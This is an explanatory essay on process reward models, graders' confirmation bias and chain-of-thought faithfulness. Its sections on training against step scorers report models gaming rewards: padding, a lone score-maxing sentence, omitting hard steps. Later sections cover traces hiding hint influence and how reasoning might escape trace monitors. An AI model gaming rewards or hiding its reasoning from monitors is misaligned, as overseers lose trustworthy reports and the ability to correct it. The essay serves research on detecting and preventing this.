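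Ought's programming tutorial, *Checking reasoning steps*, uses a problem about how many cookies each of 16 people gets if Beth bakes eight dozen. A language model rates the four steps of the solution as 76%, 57%, 51% and 83% likely to be correct. The table compares this solution with one of fifty steps that are each 99% likely to be correct.

| Rule | Four steps in the cookie problem | Fifty steps at 0.99 |
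|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Last step | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The product falls quickly as steps are added. At 99% per step, it drops below one half at step 69. It also favours short solutions. Four steps at 90% give 0.66, more than fifty steps at 99%, although each step of the longer solution is far more reliable.

The fifty-step figure assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they often cluster on the problems a model finds hard, so the figure doesn't prove that long reasoning can't be trusted. A model that gets 10% of its steps wrong on one problem in ten and makes no mistakes on the rest still averages 99% accuracy per step, yet about 90% of its fifty-step solutions contain no error. Independence is less of a problem in the cookie example, because the question in Ought's prompt is whether each step is correct *assuming the earlier ones are*,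 and probabilities of that kind can be multiplied.

The calculation also ignores that a reasoning model may go back and correct a mistake, and can then still reach a sound conclusion. If the model in the fifty-step case corrected four out of five of its errors, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected one would rise from 61% to about 90%.

The scores themselves may be wrong. All four steps of the cookie solution are correct, as is its answer of six cookies each, so the 0.18 reflects the scorer's low confidence rather than a weak argument. A scorer may also give high scores to all fifty steps of a wrong solution if it misreads the question in the same way as the model that solved it, and multiplying those scores won't reveal the misreading.

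### Why a step is harder to grade than an answer

An answer key lists one answer per problem, but there are usually many ways to reach that answer, and nobody has written down in advance which intermediate claims each should include. Uesato and colleagues recommended feedback on answers where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and feedback on steps elsewhere. People therefore most want step scores in the fields where the scores are hardest to check. *PRO-Step* notes that research has stayed concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct. Exceptions include *BioPRM* (2026), which scores the steps of biology laboratory protocols.

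A step scorer grades only the steps that are written, so it has no step to mark wrong when something is left out. In an example from *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024), a model's note on a patient with neck strain omits a planned MRI scan. No line of the note contains that error, so the scorer's designers added a separate completeness score for each medical problem. The grader has to know what the note should have contained, as with the legal memo that overlooks an exception.

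Labels are expensive, and people disagree about them. *VersaPRM* (2025) gives written criteria that require a good step to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate in its context and insightful. A step in the wrong direction can still qualify if it was reasonable to try, while a step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad even if it is true. Applying these rules takes judgment, and the last one penalises reasoning for being difficult. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels in OpenAI's 800,000-step collection are wrong. Automatic graders also have trouble separating good reasoning from bad. One small model in Ding and colleagues' tests caught 98% of the flawed positives, but 31% of its flags were wrong, and such models often flagged trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

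Style can also influence the scorer, but in one study of ordinary text, insensitivity to logic was the more serious weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword, pad or shorten solutions from ProcessBench without changing the mathematics. Two widely used step scorers changed their scores by 0.04 or less on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, Qwen's scorer lowered its score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's lowered its score by only 0.15.

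Style mattered much more when the researchers searched for text that would raise the score. They looked for a 100-token string to append to eight flawed solutions, and found one that raised the average score a smaller Skywork model gave them from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the model's score on eight other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Such strings were mostly connecting words like "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. The Qwen scorer resisted this attack completely.

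### Training against a step scorer

Reinforcement learning also searches for text that raises the score, even without hostile intent. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on AIME problems with the same group-relative method that developers use with answer keys, but used a step scorer's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

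To find out what the model had learned, they gave it new problems and had its solutions reworded. The average score on these problems was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, but rewording the solutions reduced the latter to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from phrasing. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because almost all the answers were still wrong.

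The Qwen scorer, which had resisted the appended strings, failed faster. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward was the minimum of the step scores, so this sentence received a perfect score because it contained no error. A test on fixed text had not revealed this problem.

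The problems were far too hard for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it had little chance to improve by solving more of them correctly. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report a fairer comparison in *VeriGate*. They trained two copies of the same model on the easier MATH problems, one rewarded by an answer check and the other by the product of the Qwen scorer's step scores, then tested both on GSM8K. The copy trained with the answer check got 71.1% right, and the other got 31.2%. These are the final results of two separate runs, not a fall from 71% to 31% as Gupta and Joshi's survey presents them.

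With a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference almost vanished (92.3% and 92.0%). The training method, rather than the model's size, may explain this, since the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the larger model, which limits how far it can drift. In the smaller model, incorrect solutions with high step scores tended to be longer and wordier than those with low ones. The problem showed when a second scorer, Math-Shepherd, graded the model trained on the Qwen scorer's scores. On a set of hard prompts, the model averaged 0.51 from the Qwen scorer but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd.

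Ding and colleagues ran into a different exploit when they rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first detected error. The model began to write only the steps it was confident about. Its solutions left out the difficult reasoning but still scored well because, as with the missing MRI, the scorer could not mark what wasn't written.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy is to give the answer check priority over the step scores. If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, training uses only the answers. It uses the step scores only when every attempt fails. In that case, they compare attempts at the level of steps, so anything that raises all the scores equally has no effect. The small model trained this way reached 72.1% on GSM8K, a point higher than with the answer check alone. Another of their experiments shows that the step scores carry information. On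 2,969 MATH problems that the model had always failed, training with the product of step scores led to 64.5% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for the answer check. Training on step scores seems useful when there is no better signal, but dangerous when they are the only target.

### A theorem in favour of outcome checks

Step scores are troublesome, and training may not need them. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under stated conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This is surprising because a single verdict on a fifty-step solution doesn't show which step deserves the credit.

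The idea resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from the totals on a pile of receipts. The learner takes traces with known total rewards, looks for step rewards that add up to those totals, and then trains on the inferred step rewards as if someone had supplied them. The theorem needs these conditions:

- The total reward is the sum of true step rewards, each depending only on the current state and the action taken there.
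- The recorded traces are independent samples from a single policy (a rule for choosing the next step, such as a fixed version of a model).
- The true reward function is among the candidates that the learner considers.
- The recorded data cover the situations that the new policy will reach. A coefficient *C* measures this, as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the old one did.

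With *n* traces of *H* steps and a set of candidate reward functions 𝓡, the following bound then holds for any policy π with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

*J*(π) is the true average reward of the policy, and the other term is its average reward according to the inferred step rewards. If solutions become twice as long and *C* stays the same, the learner needs eight times as many traces to keep the same bound. That is a substantial increase, but much smaller than the exponential growth earlier analyses allowed for.

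Coverage is the hardest condition for language models to meet. If the state is all the text written so far, two traces that differ in one word never return to the same state, so the old policy must have had a reasonable chance of writing every complete trace that the new one will write. The comparison still holds, because the standard theory of learning from step rewards relies on the same condition.

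The result is a serious argument against paying for step labels just to get more correct answers, and it fits what Uesato and colleagues found about final answers. It does not show that the traces are sound, because *J* is an average of whatever the outcome check rewards. If the check rewards the answer 1/4, then crossing out the 6s earns full reward, and a policy that always does so can be optimal. The inferred step rewards are not a guide to validity either. The data may not determine which of two steps earned the reward, just as receipts that always list bread and butter together determine only their combined price.

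Jia and colleagues' second result has the same limit. They prove that a step's *advantage*, meaning how much the step changes a policy's expected success, is a good reward for that step. They also prove that rewarding the expected success itself, which sampled labels estimate, can misdirect training. If a model simplifies 16/64 correctly 60% of the time from the start and 95% of the time after crossing out the 6s, that invalid step has an advantage of +0.35.

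### Checking the claims with a program

A learned scorer predicts whether a step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using one brings back two problems that answer-checking programs had removed, because its scores are opaque and can be gamed. It argues that programs should check the steps too. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* does this for chess and calls it *verifiable process supervision*.

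The researchers first fine-tuned models on 10,000 synthetic traces with a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the trace includes whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play would probably continue, and the player's resulting chance of winning. The trace ends with the best move. Because each claim appears in a predictable place, a program can extract it and compare it with the rules or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. During reinforcement learning, the reward combines the quality of the chosen move with a weighted average of the scores for the claims. The weights shift towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong, so it can't get most of the reward from the easy ones.

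They ran the same comparison on GSM8K, where the program checks the arithmetic in each step and whether the final answer matches the trace's conclusion. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chess and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarding outcomes only | Rewarding outcomes and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: best move found | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
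| Chess: chosen move is the one the trace rates highest | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Chess: average error in claimed chance of winning | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K: correct answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K: correct arithmetic claims | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K: answer matches the trace | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

Rewarding outcomes alone made the chess model much better at choosing moves, but in nearly 70% of positions it didn't choose the move its own analysis had rated highest. A second chess model had the same problem to a lesser degree, with agreement between its analysis and its moves falling from 96% to 72%. On GSM8K, rewarding outcomes alone weakened the link between trace and answer, but the arithmetic itself improved slightly, contrary to the paper's abstract. Adding the claims to the reward fixed these faults without reducing accuracy.

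The fixed format also helps with omissions, because a missing claim leaves a visible gap. But it works only for omissions its designers foresaw, and only where a program has something to compare each claim with. A program can check claims about chess against the Stockfish engine, but there is no equivalent for a legal memo.

Even in arithmetic, the program checks whether a step is true, not whether the model's reasoning for it was valid. Given the line "16/64 = 1/4", it would do the division and mark the step correct, however the model reached it.

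## Why models approve bad reasoning that ends in the right answer

A teacher can mark "16/64 = 1/4" by working out the fraction and giving full marks if the answer matches, without reading the pupil's reasoning. This usually works, because right answers usually come from sound reasoning. Testing whether a grader does this requires solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 such solutions for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They gave the full set to nine reasoning models and a sample of the easier ones to 195 people.

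### Planting the flaws

The researchers began with sound solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench. They spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways and kept the original answer:

- **Missing premises (258 items).** They deleted a fact from the question, so it no longer has a definite answer, but the solution uses the fact anyway.
- **Shuffled reasoning (259).** They put the steps in random order, so some steps rely on results that appear only later.
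- **Missing reasoning (228).** They removed a step that the conclusion depends on.
- **Circular reasoning (256).** They had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a confident, academic-sounding solution that asserts the answer without deriving it.

They also made two control sets. One contains sound solutions with right answers. The other contains solutions Gemini 3 Flash wrote, each with a plausible mistake and a wrong answer.

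Graders marked each solution from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (entirely correct), using a rubric and six worked examples. The analysis counted a mark as right if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got anything lower. Models and people also solved problems themselves.

| Task | Items for models | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 861 | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
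| Grade sound reasoning, right answer | 861 | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Grade flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 861 | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Grade flawed reasoning, right answer | 1,001 | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 correctly graded 25.2% of the flawed solutions with right answers, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, 83.4%. The best dedicated step scorer in the study reached 67.8%. Models caught most of the circular solutions, but many had trouble with shuffled ones, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

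People scored only about six points lower when grading than when solving. They also took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, as the usual argument for human oversight assumes. The models wrote more when grading these flawed solutions than when solving, so checking was not quicker for them.

The comparison somewhat favors people. Their 240 items all came from grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition mathematics, on which they did worse. People were also stricter, marking down 16.9% of the sound solutions. Youden's *J*, which accounts for both kinds of error, is 0.58 for people, at most 0.48 for GPT-5, and at least 0.74 for Claude Fable 5, so the best model was better than these volunteers at telling flawed solutions from sound ones.

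The gap between producing and evaluating is also measured with two different kinds of check. Solving was scored by an outcome check, so a model that skipped a step but got the right answer received full credit. Grading was scored by whether the model noticed such flaws in someone else's work. Ding and colleagues found so many flawed positives among models' correct solutions that the models would probably score lower as producers if someone graded their solutions by the same rubric.

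### The toy-truck solution

In one of the problems, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. In an ordinary solution, *t* is the number of trucks, so *t* + 2*t* = 60 and *t* = 20.

The circular solution contains no equations or calculations. It cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives the number of trucks as "axiomatically mandated to be 20". Its stated reasons are that 20 is the number which, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", and that any other number of trucks would not give the collection in the question.

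GPT-6 Astra gave it a 3. It credited the student with explaining that the number of trucks plus twice that number makes 60. It then wrote out the equation, solved it and confirmed that 20 + 40 = 60. It called the invented principles unnecessary but did not take off a mark for them.

The solution doesn't explain how to get to 20. GPT-6 Astra worked that out itself and gave the student credit for it. A lenient teacher might still defend that grade, because the solution states the condition that determines the answer and a reader can confirm that 20 meets it.

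### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to *answer confirmation bias*. When a model can easily produce the right answer and sees that answer in a solution, it becomes more inclined to accept the solution's reasoning too. The earlier *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) argued that mathematics leaves little room for confirmation bias because a problem typically has one correct answer. In Sun and colleagues' account, the bias comes from confirming that one answer.

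Some of the evidence comes from the graders' reasoning traces, or from summaries where the developer hides the trace. The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 label each one for whether the grader solved the problem itself or followed the solution line by line, and whether it missed the flaw, excused it or penalised it. The graders often solved the problem first, and they often missed or excused the flaw. The excuses largely disappeared when the solution's final answer was wrong.

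These labels are rough. The researchers labelled 100 traces by hand and agreed with Haiku about 74% of the time. Haiku's errors made the graders look worse than they were. Haiku labelled at least 44 of the 100 traces as missing or excusing the flaw, while the researchers counted 35.

A trace may also misrepresent how a model reached its verdict, so the researchers examined the *activations* of four open models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes from the text. The researchers trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The training examples were sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. The probe for GPT-oss-20B was right up to 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds, but less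 than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. Probes applied at successive points in the model's reasoning rated these accepted flawed solutions about 50% likely to be valid at the start and over 80% just before the verdict.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of the reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, because in its training examples the reasoning was valid exactly when the model accepted it. Such a probe would be wrong about every flawed solution the model accepts, and its estimate of validity would rise as the verdict approached, whatever had caused the mistake. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) gives this explanation some support, because it found that a verifier's tendency to accept or reject a step is encoded in the activations.

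For a more informative breakdown by type of flaw, the researchers trained a probe on all the groups, including the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, but the probe classed 84.0% of them as invalid. Even if the probe was right about every shuffled solution the model rejected, it must also have been right about nearly four in five of those the model accepted. So the activations often contained evidence of the shuffling even when the model accepted the solution. With missing premises, the probe did no better than the model (66.4% against 68.2%), which suggests that the model failed to detect the gap in the solutions it accepted.

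### Swapping the answer

To test whether the answer causes the verdict, the researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies with 1 added to the answer. They ran the model on each copy and recorded its activations at the position of the wrong answer. Then they ran the model on the original solution and replaced its activations at that position with the recorded ones, a technique called *causal patching*. This made the model process the right answer in the text as if it were the wrong one.

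| Model | Verdicts flipped by editing the text | By patching every layer | By patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly affects the verdict, as it should. Adding 1 to the answer introduces a second error, so a grader that missed the first flaw for an unrelated reason would still be right to reject the altered version. In one published example, a solution simplifies an algebraic expression using only invented axioms. GPT-oss-20B accepted it, then rejected the altered version because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. To show that the right answer had led the grader to overlook the flaw, the researchers would have to count only the rejections that mention the flaw.

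The control set with wrong answers has a similar weakness. Its solutions contain arithmetic slips, wrong formulas and misread questions, which may be easier to spot than a shuffled or missing step. The researchers ruled out writing style as the explanation by testing five models on 240 new wrong solutions written in the style of the originals. The models still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them. But the researchers did not test the same flaws in both solutions with right answers and solutions with wrong ones.

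Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They varied separately whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was true. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it correctly rejected 98.0% of invalid syllogisms with false conclusions, but only 67.5% of those with true ones. Psychologists had found the same bias in people in 1983.

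Writing out the reasoning greatly reduced the influence of plausibility on the verdict. In Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to 0.014, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (plausibility alone determines the verdict). This is hard to reconcile with the newer study, where models reasoned at length and still accepted bad solutions. The difference may be that a syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, whereas a solution with a gap can lead the reader to supply the missing step.

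### Is a skipped step a flaw?

In another problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, omitting the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission, attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally, and gave the solution a 3.

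Many teachers would also accept a solution with missing steps, and the human graders were close to chance on such solutions. Under the rubric, graders should mark down "logical leaps", but none of the six worked examples loses marks for a skipped step. Some of the low scores on these items may therefore reflect disagreement about how much detail a solution needs.

That defence doesn't work for shuffled solutions. In one of the worked examples, a shuffled solution gets a 1, with the explanation that its illogical order is a significant error. GPT-5.4 still gave a shuffled solution a 3, calling the order "not ideal". Together with the probe results, this looks more like dismissing the disorder when the answer is right than failing to notice it. The defence also fails for missing premises, because in another example a student who invents the missing facts gets a 0.

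Experts also disagree about how serious a flaw is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marking the same solution out of 7 gave identical marks only 58% of the time, but were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the expert grades.

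### Evidence from other tests

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran the closest independent test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They asked models to write a right answer with wrong reasoning, then asked each model to judge its own output in a separate prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ten models averaged 0.58. They averaged 0.79 when both the answer and the reasoning were meant to be wrong. The difference fits answer confirmation bias, and it was large for GPT-5, which scored −0.05 in the first case and 0.59 in the second.

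The scores don't improve steadily with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro got 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 got 0.33, and the much older GPT-4o got a perfect 1.00. But a model can score well by writing cruder mistakes, which are easier to recognise, or score badly by failing to write a real mistake. In Sun and colleagues' study, where every model graded the same solutions, newer models generally did better. The researchers suspect that training on outcomes causes the bias, though they did not test this. They also think some developers may have already found a way to reduce it, based on the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

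In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted 70% of the middle steps from sound solutions and asked three older models to rate how complete the reasoning was. The average rating was still about 3 out of 4. But when asked to find an error, the same models reported errors in 40% to 55% of solutions that had none.

Models also fill gaps in reasoning when there is no answer to confirm. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution derives a conclusion without citing the rule that justifies it. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found the same behavior in models grading olympiad proofs. Some verifiers repeated the flawed argument and approved it, and others invented the missing justification. In many such problems the question states what to prove, so every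 attempt ends with the right conclusion. Answer confirmation bias may be one case of a wider tendency to repair an argument while reading it.

Naik and colleagues made use of this tendency. In one prompt, they ask the model to repair the proof, then mark it incorrect if it needed any substantial repair. With twelve such prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was able to find 137 of 140 known errors under at least one of them. But some of the prompts were too strict to use alone and rejected as many as 37% of correct proofs. Accepting a proof only if at least eight of the twelve verdicts were favourable raised the accuracy of small models by up to 9.1 percentage points, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs.

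In research mathematics too, stricter grading led models to judge more proofs more harshly than experts did. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) collected proofs of formulas that a computer can check numerically, so a formula could be right while its proof was wrong. Three small models, including GPT-6 Luna, rated the written proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed. They agreed with experts 66.2% of the time and were more lenient 20.0% of the time. The researchers then gave the models a summary of each proof, a list of possible problems and a comparison with any accompanying code. The share of verdicts that rated a defective proof correct fell from 7.1% to 4.9%, but the share that were harsher than the experts' rose from 13.9% to 18.0%, and overall agreement fell to 63.3%.

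## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A process check grades the text of a solution. The grade shows how well the model reasoned only if that text produced the answer, and it may not have, because a language model computes its answer from the question as well as from the text it has written. A model that has memorised the answer to a problem may write a page of sound algebra and then give the same answer it would have given without the algebra.

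Suppose a prompt asks a model to simplify 16/64 and adds that a teacher got 1/4. The model's trace divides the top and bottom by 16, and its answer is 1/4. The trace is *valid* because its steps are correct and establish the answer. But it *caused* the answer only if a different trace would have led to a different answer. The trace may also *leave out* something that influenced the answer, such as the teacher's remark. If the model answers 1/16 when the remark is removed from the prompt, the remark influenced the original answer.

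A trace can also be faithful without being valid. If a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s and writes that it did so, the trace accurately describes a bad method. Step scorers and model judges mostly check validity. To study the other two questions, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

The most common experiment tests for omissions:

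1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint's influence.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023, using models that wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models in 2025. Both groups found that answers often followed a hint that the written reasoning left out.

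*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with open weights. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also differed between models from the same developer. DeepSeek's older R1 had a rate of 74.8%.

These rates depend partly on who or what grades the traces. *Lie to Me* takes its main figures from the verdicts of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but it also uses a second, two-stage method. By Sonnet's verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 81.0%. The second method put them much further apart, at 94.7% and 71.9%. Graders may disagree about whether a sentence such as "the professor suggests C, but I should work it out" counts as acknowledging the hint.

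Chance can also distort the result, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions, but would have switched on 20 of them without the hint. The hint did not influence those 20 answers, so even a perfectly faithful model would score only 80%.

A larger limitation is that a hint is easy to mention because it is written in the prompt, unlike a half-remembered solution from the training data or a habit of choosing the longest option. The rate at which models mention planted hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often they leave out other influences.

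### Removing and corrupting steps

Researchers test whether a trace caused the answer by editing it. They can delete a step, have the model continue from the shortened trace, and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. For a question *x*, a trace *z* and an answer *y*, the effect of step *i* is

$$\Delta_i=P(y\mid x,z)-P(y\mid x,z\text{ without step }i)$$

A value near zero means that the model would have given the same answer without the step. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models on mathematics questions had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Cutting half of the steps barely reduced the models' performance.

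A step may have been useful even if deleting it has no measurable effect on the answer. Suppose a trace calculates 40 − 15 = 25 and then confirms that 25 + 15 = 40. Deleting either line leaves the answer unchanged, because the other line contains the same information. Deleting a check that found no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, though the check would have mattered if there had been a mistake. Deleting half the steps at once removes some of this redundancy, but the model may then redo the missing work.

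Another way is to replace a step with a false one. If the line becomes 40 − 15 = 35 and the model then answers 35, it used the line. If it still answers 25, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the line or noticed the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down.

The most drastic test is to corrupt the reasoning traces a model learns from. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones. This is like teaching a model to simplify 16/64 by showing it the working for 13/39 followed by the answer 1/4. According to Quanta Magazine, the change did not make the model any worse at a formal reasoning task. A model that the laboratory trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution. In a 2024 study from New York University, strings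 of dots worked as well as a readable chain of thought in some settings.

These results show that a reasoning trace can help a model even when the trace's meaning does not. They come from particular tasks and from models that researchers could train or edit, so they don't show how often this happens in a large commercial model. In a milder example, the chess model trained only on outcomes often chose a move that its own analysis had not rated highest.

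### Three readings of the evidence

Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". On this view, the trace fills the model's input with text that makes a good answer more probable, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory. The words don't have to form an argument, which would explain why dots can work and why an invalid trace can precede a right answer. He adds that, given how language models are trained, describing each step of the reasoning should be harder for them than guessing the solution. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and he doesn't dispute that the models solve hard problems.

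Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the narrower claim that writing a trace improves accuracy, that the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed. She thinks whether this matters depends on how the model is used. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins, without knowing how it makes its predictions. But people also want to trust models when they can't verify the result, and in those cases she thinks the right answer should come for the right reason.

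Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with much of this criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to an OpenAI model's proof that settled the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, in May 2026. He said anyone can read the chain of thought. But OpenAI published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help, so outsiders can't use it to test whether the original trace produced the proof.

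Bubeck also rejects a 2025 study by Apple researchers, who found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. He blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. His reply doesn't address whether the models' written reasoning shows how they solve the study's puzzles. A new model could solve all of them while writing text that had little to do with its answers.

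It is also fair to object that the experiments on traces are old. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. But the success of those systems doesn't show whether Bubeck or Kambhampati is right, because both expect correct answers. A better test is whether a model can still get the answer when it can't write out its reasoning.

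### Tasks that require writing

A typical language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another before it must write something. Suppose a model is asked to start with 5 and repeat the same step twelve times: triple the number, add 2 and keep the remainder after dividing by 11. Each round needs the result of the one before. A model that writes the intermediate results (6, 9, 7, 1 and so on) can read them back and continue, so it can carry out a much longer calculation than its layers allow in one pass.

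Dots give the model more positions at which to compute, but do not record results that the next pass can start from. They can therefore help with work that divides into parallel parts, but they do not remove the limit on long chains of dependent steps. If a task exceeds that limit and the model has not memorised the answer or found a shortcut, some of the computation has to go through the written text.

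In a stricter version of the hint experiment, the hint is a calculation that the model has to work out to learn which option the hint favours. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extends an earlier experiment of this kind to eleven models and several families of hints, including one that repeats a calculation many times. For each pair of model and hint, the researchers compared how much the model needed its written reasoning to follow the hint with how often it followed the hint without mentioning it.

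Models rarely followed a hint without mentioning it, whether or not they needed to write out their reasoning to work it out. The researchers had expected open reasoning to disappear when models didn't need it. This result is more encouraging about current models than the computational argument alone would suggest, and it counts against a strong reading of Kambhampati's view, on which the content of the trace hardly matters.

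Reasoning that a model writes out of habit is also less secure, because training might remove the habit without hurting the model's performance. Training can't easily remove reasoning that the model needs to write without also removing the ability that depends on it. The researchers suspect that earlier training produced the habit, and they warn that it could disappear if developers train a model against a monitor that reads its trace. They also did not instruct their models to conceal anything.

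Even a trace that carries real computation may be hard to read correctly, because a model could use ordinary words with unusual meanings. But reading traces is useful in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposes tests for this, found that a monitor that could read the trace outperformed one that saw only the model's actions. The leading models it tested were generally but not perfectly *monitorable*, meaning the monitor could usually identify the behaviour it was looking for. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

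### What makes unwritten reasoning possible

How much a model can work out without writing it down changes as developers build better models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how each stage of development affects this ability and *controllability*, a model's ability to control what appears in its trace. The researchers treat both as indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

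Unwritten reasoning improves as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training, before developers teach it to reason at length. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁ to *w*_N, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives each actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

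The link probably exists because people often write down results without the working. If a text describes Henry's bicycle trip and then gives only the distance between his two stops, a model can predict "25" reliably only by doing both subtractions before it writes the token. Training a model to predict such text better also trains it to do more of the work internally.

OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. One possible change is to run the text through the same layers several times before producing each token, which lets the model carry out a longer chain of operations without writing it out. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes reports that GPT-6 Astra works this way. draganover also collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with stronger unwritten reasoning, and asks other developers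 to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

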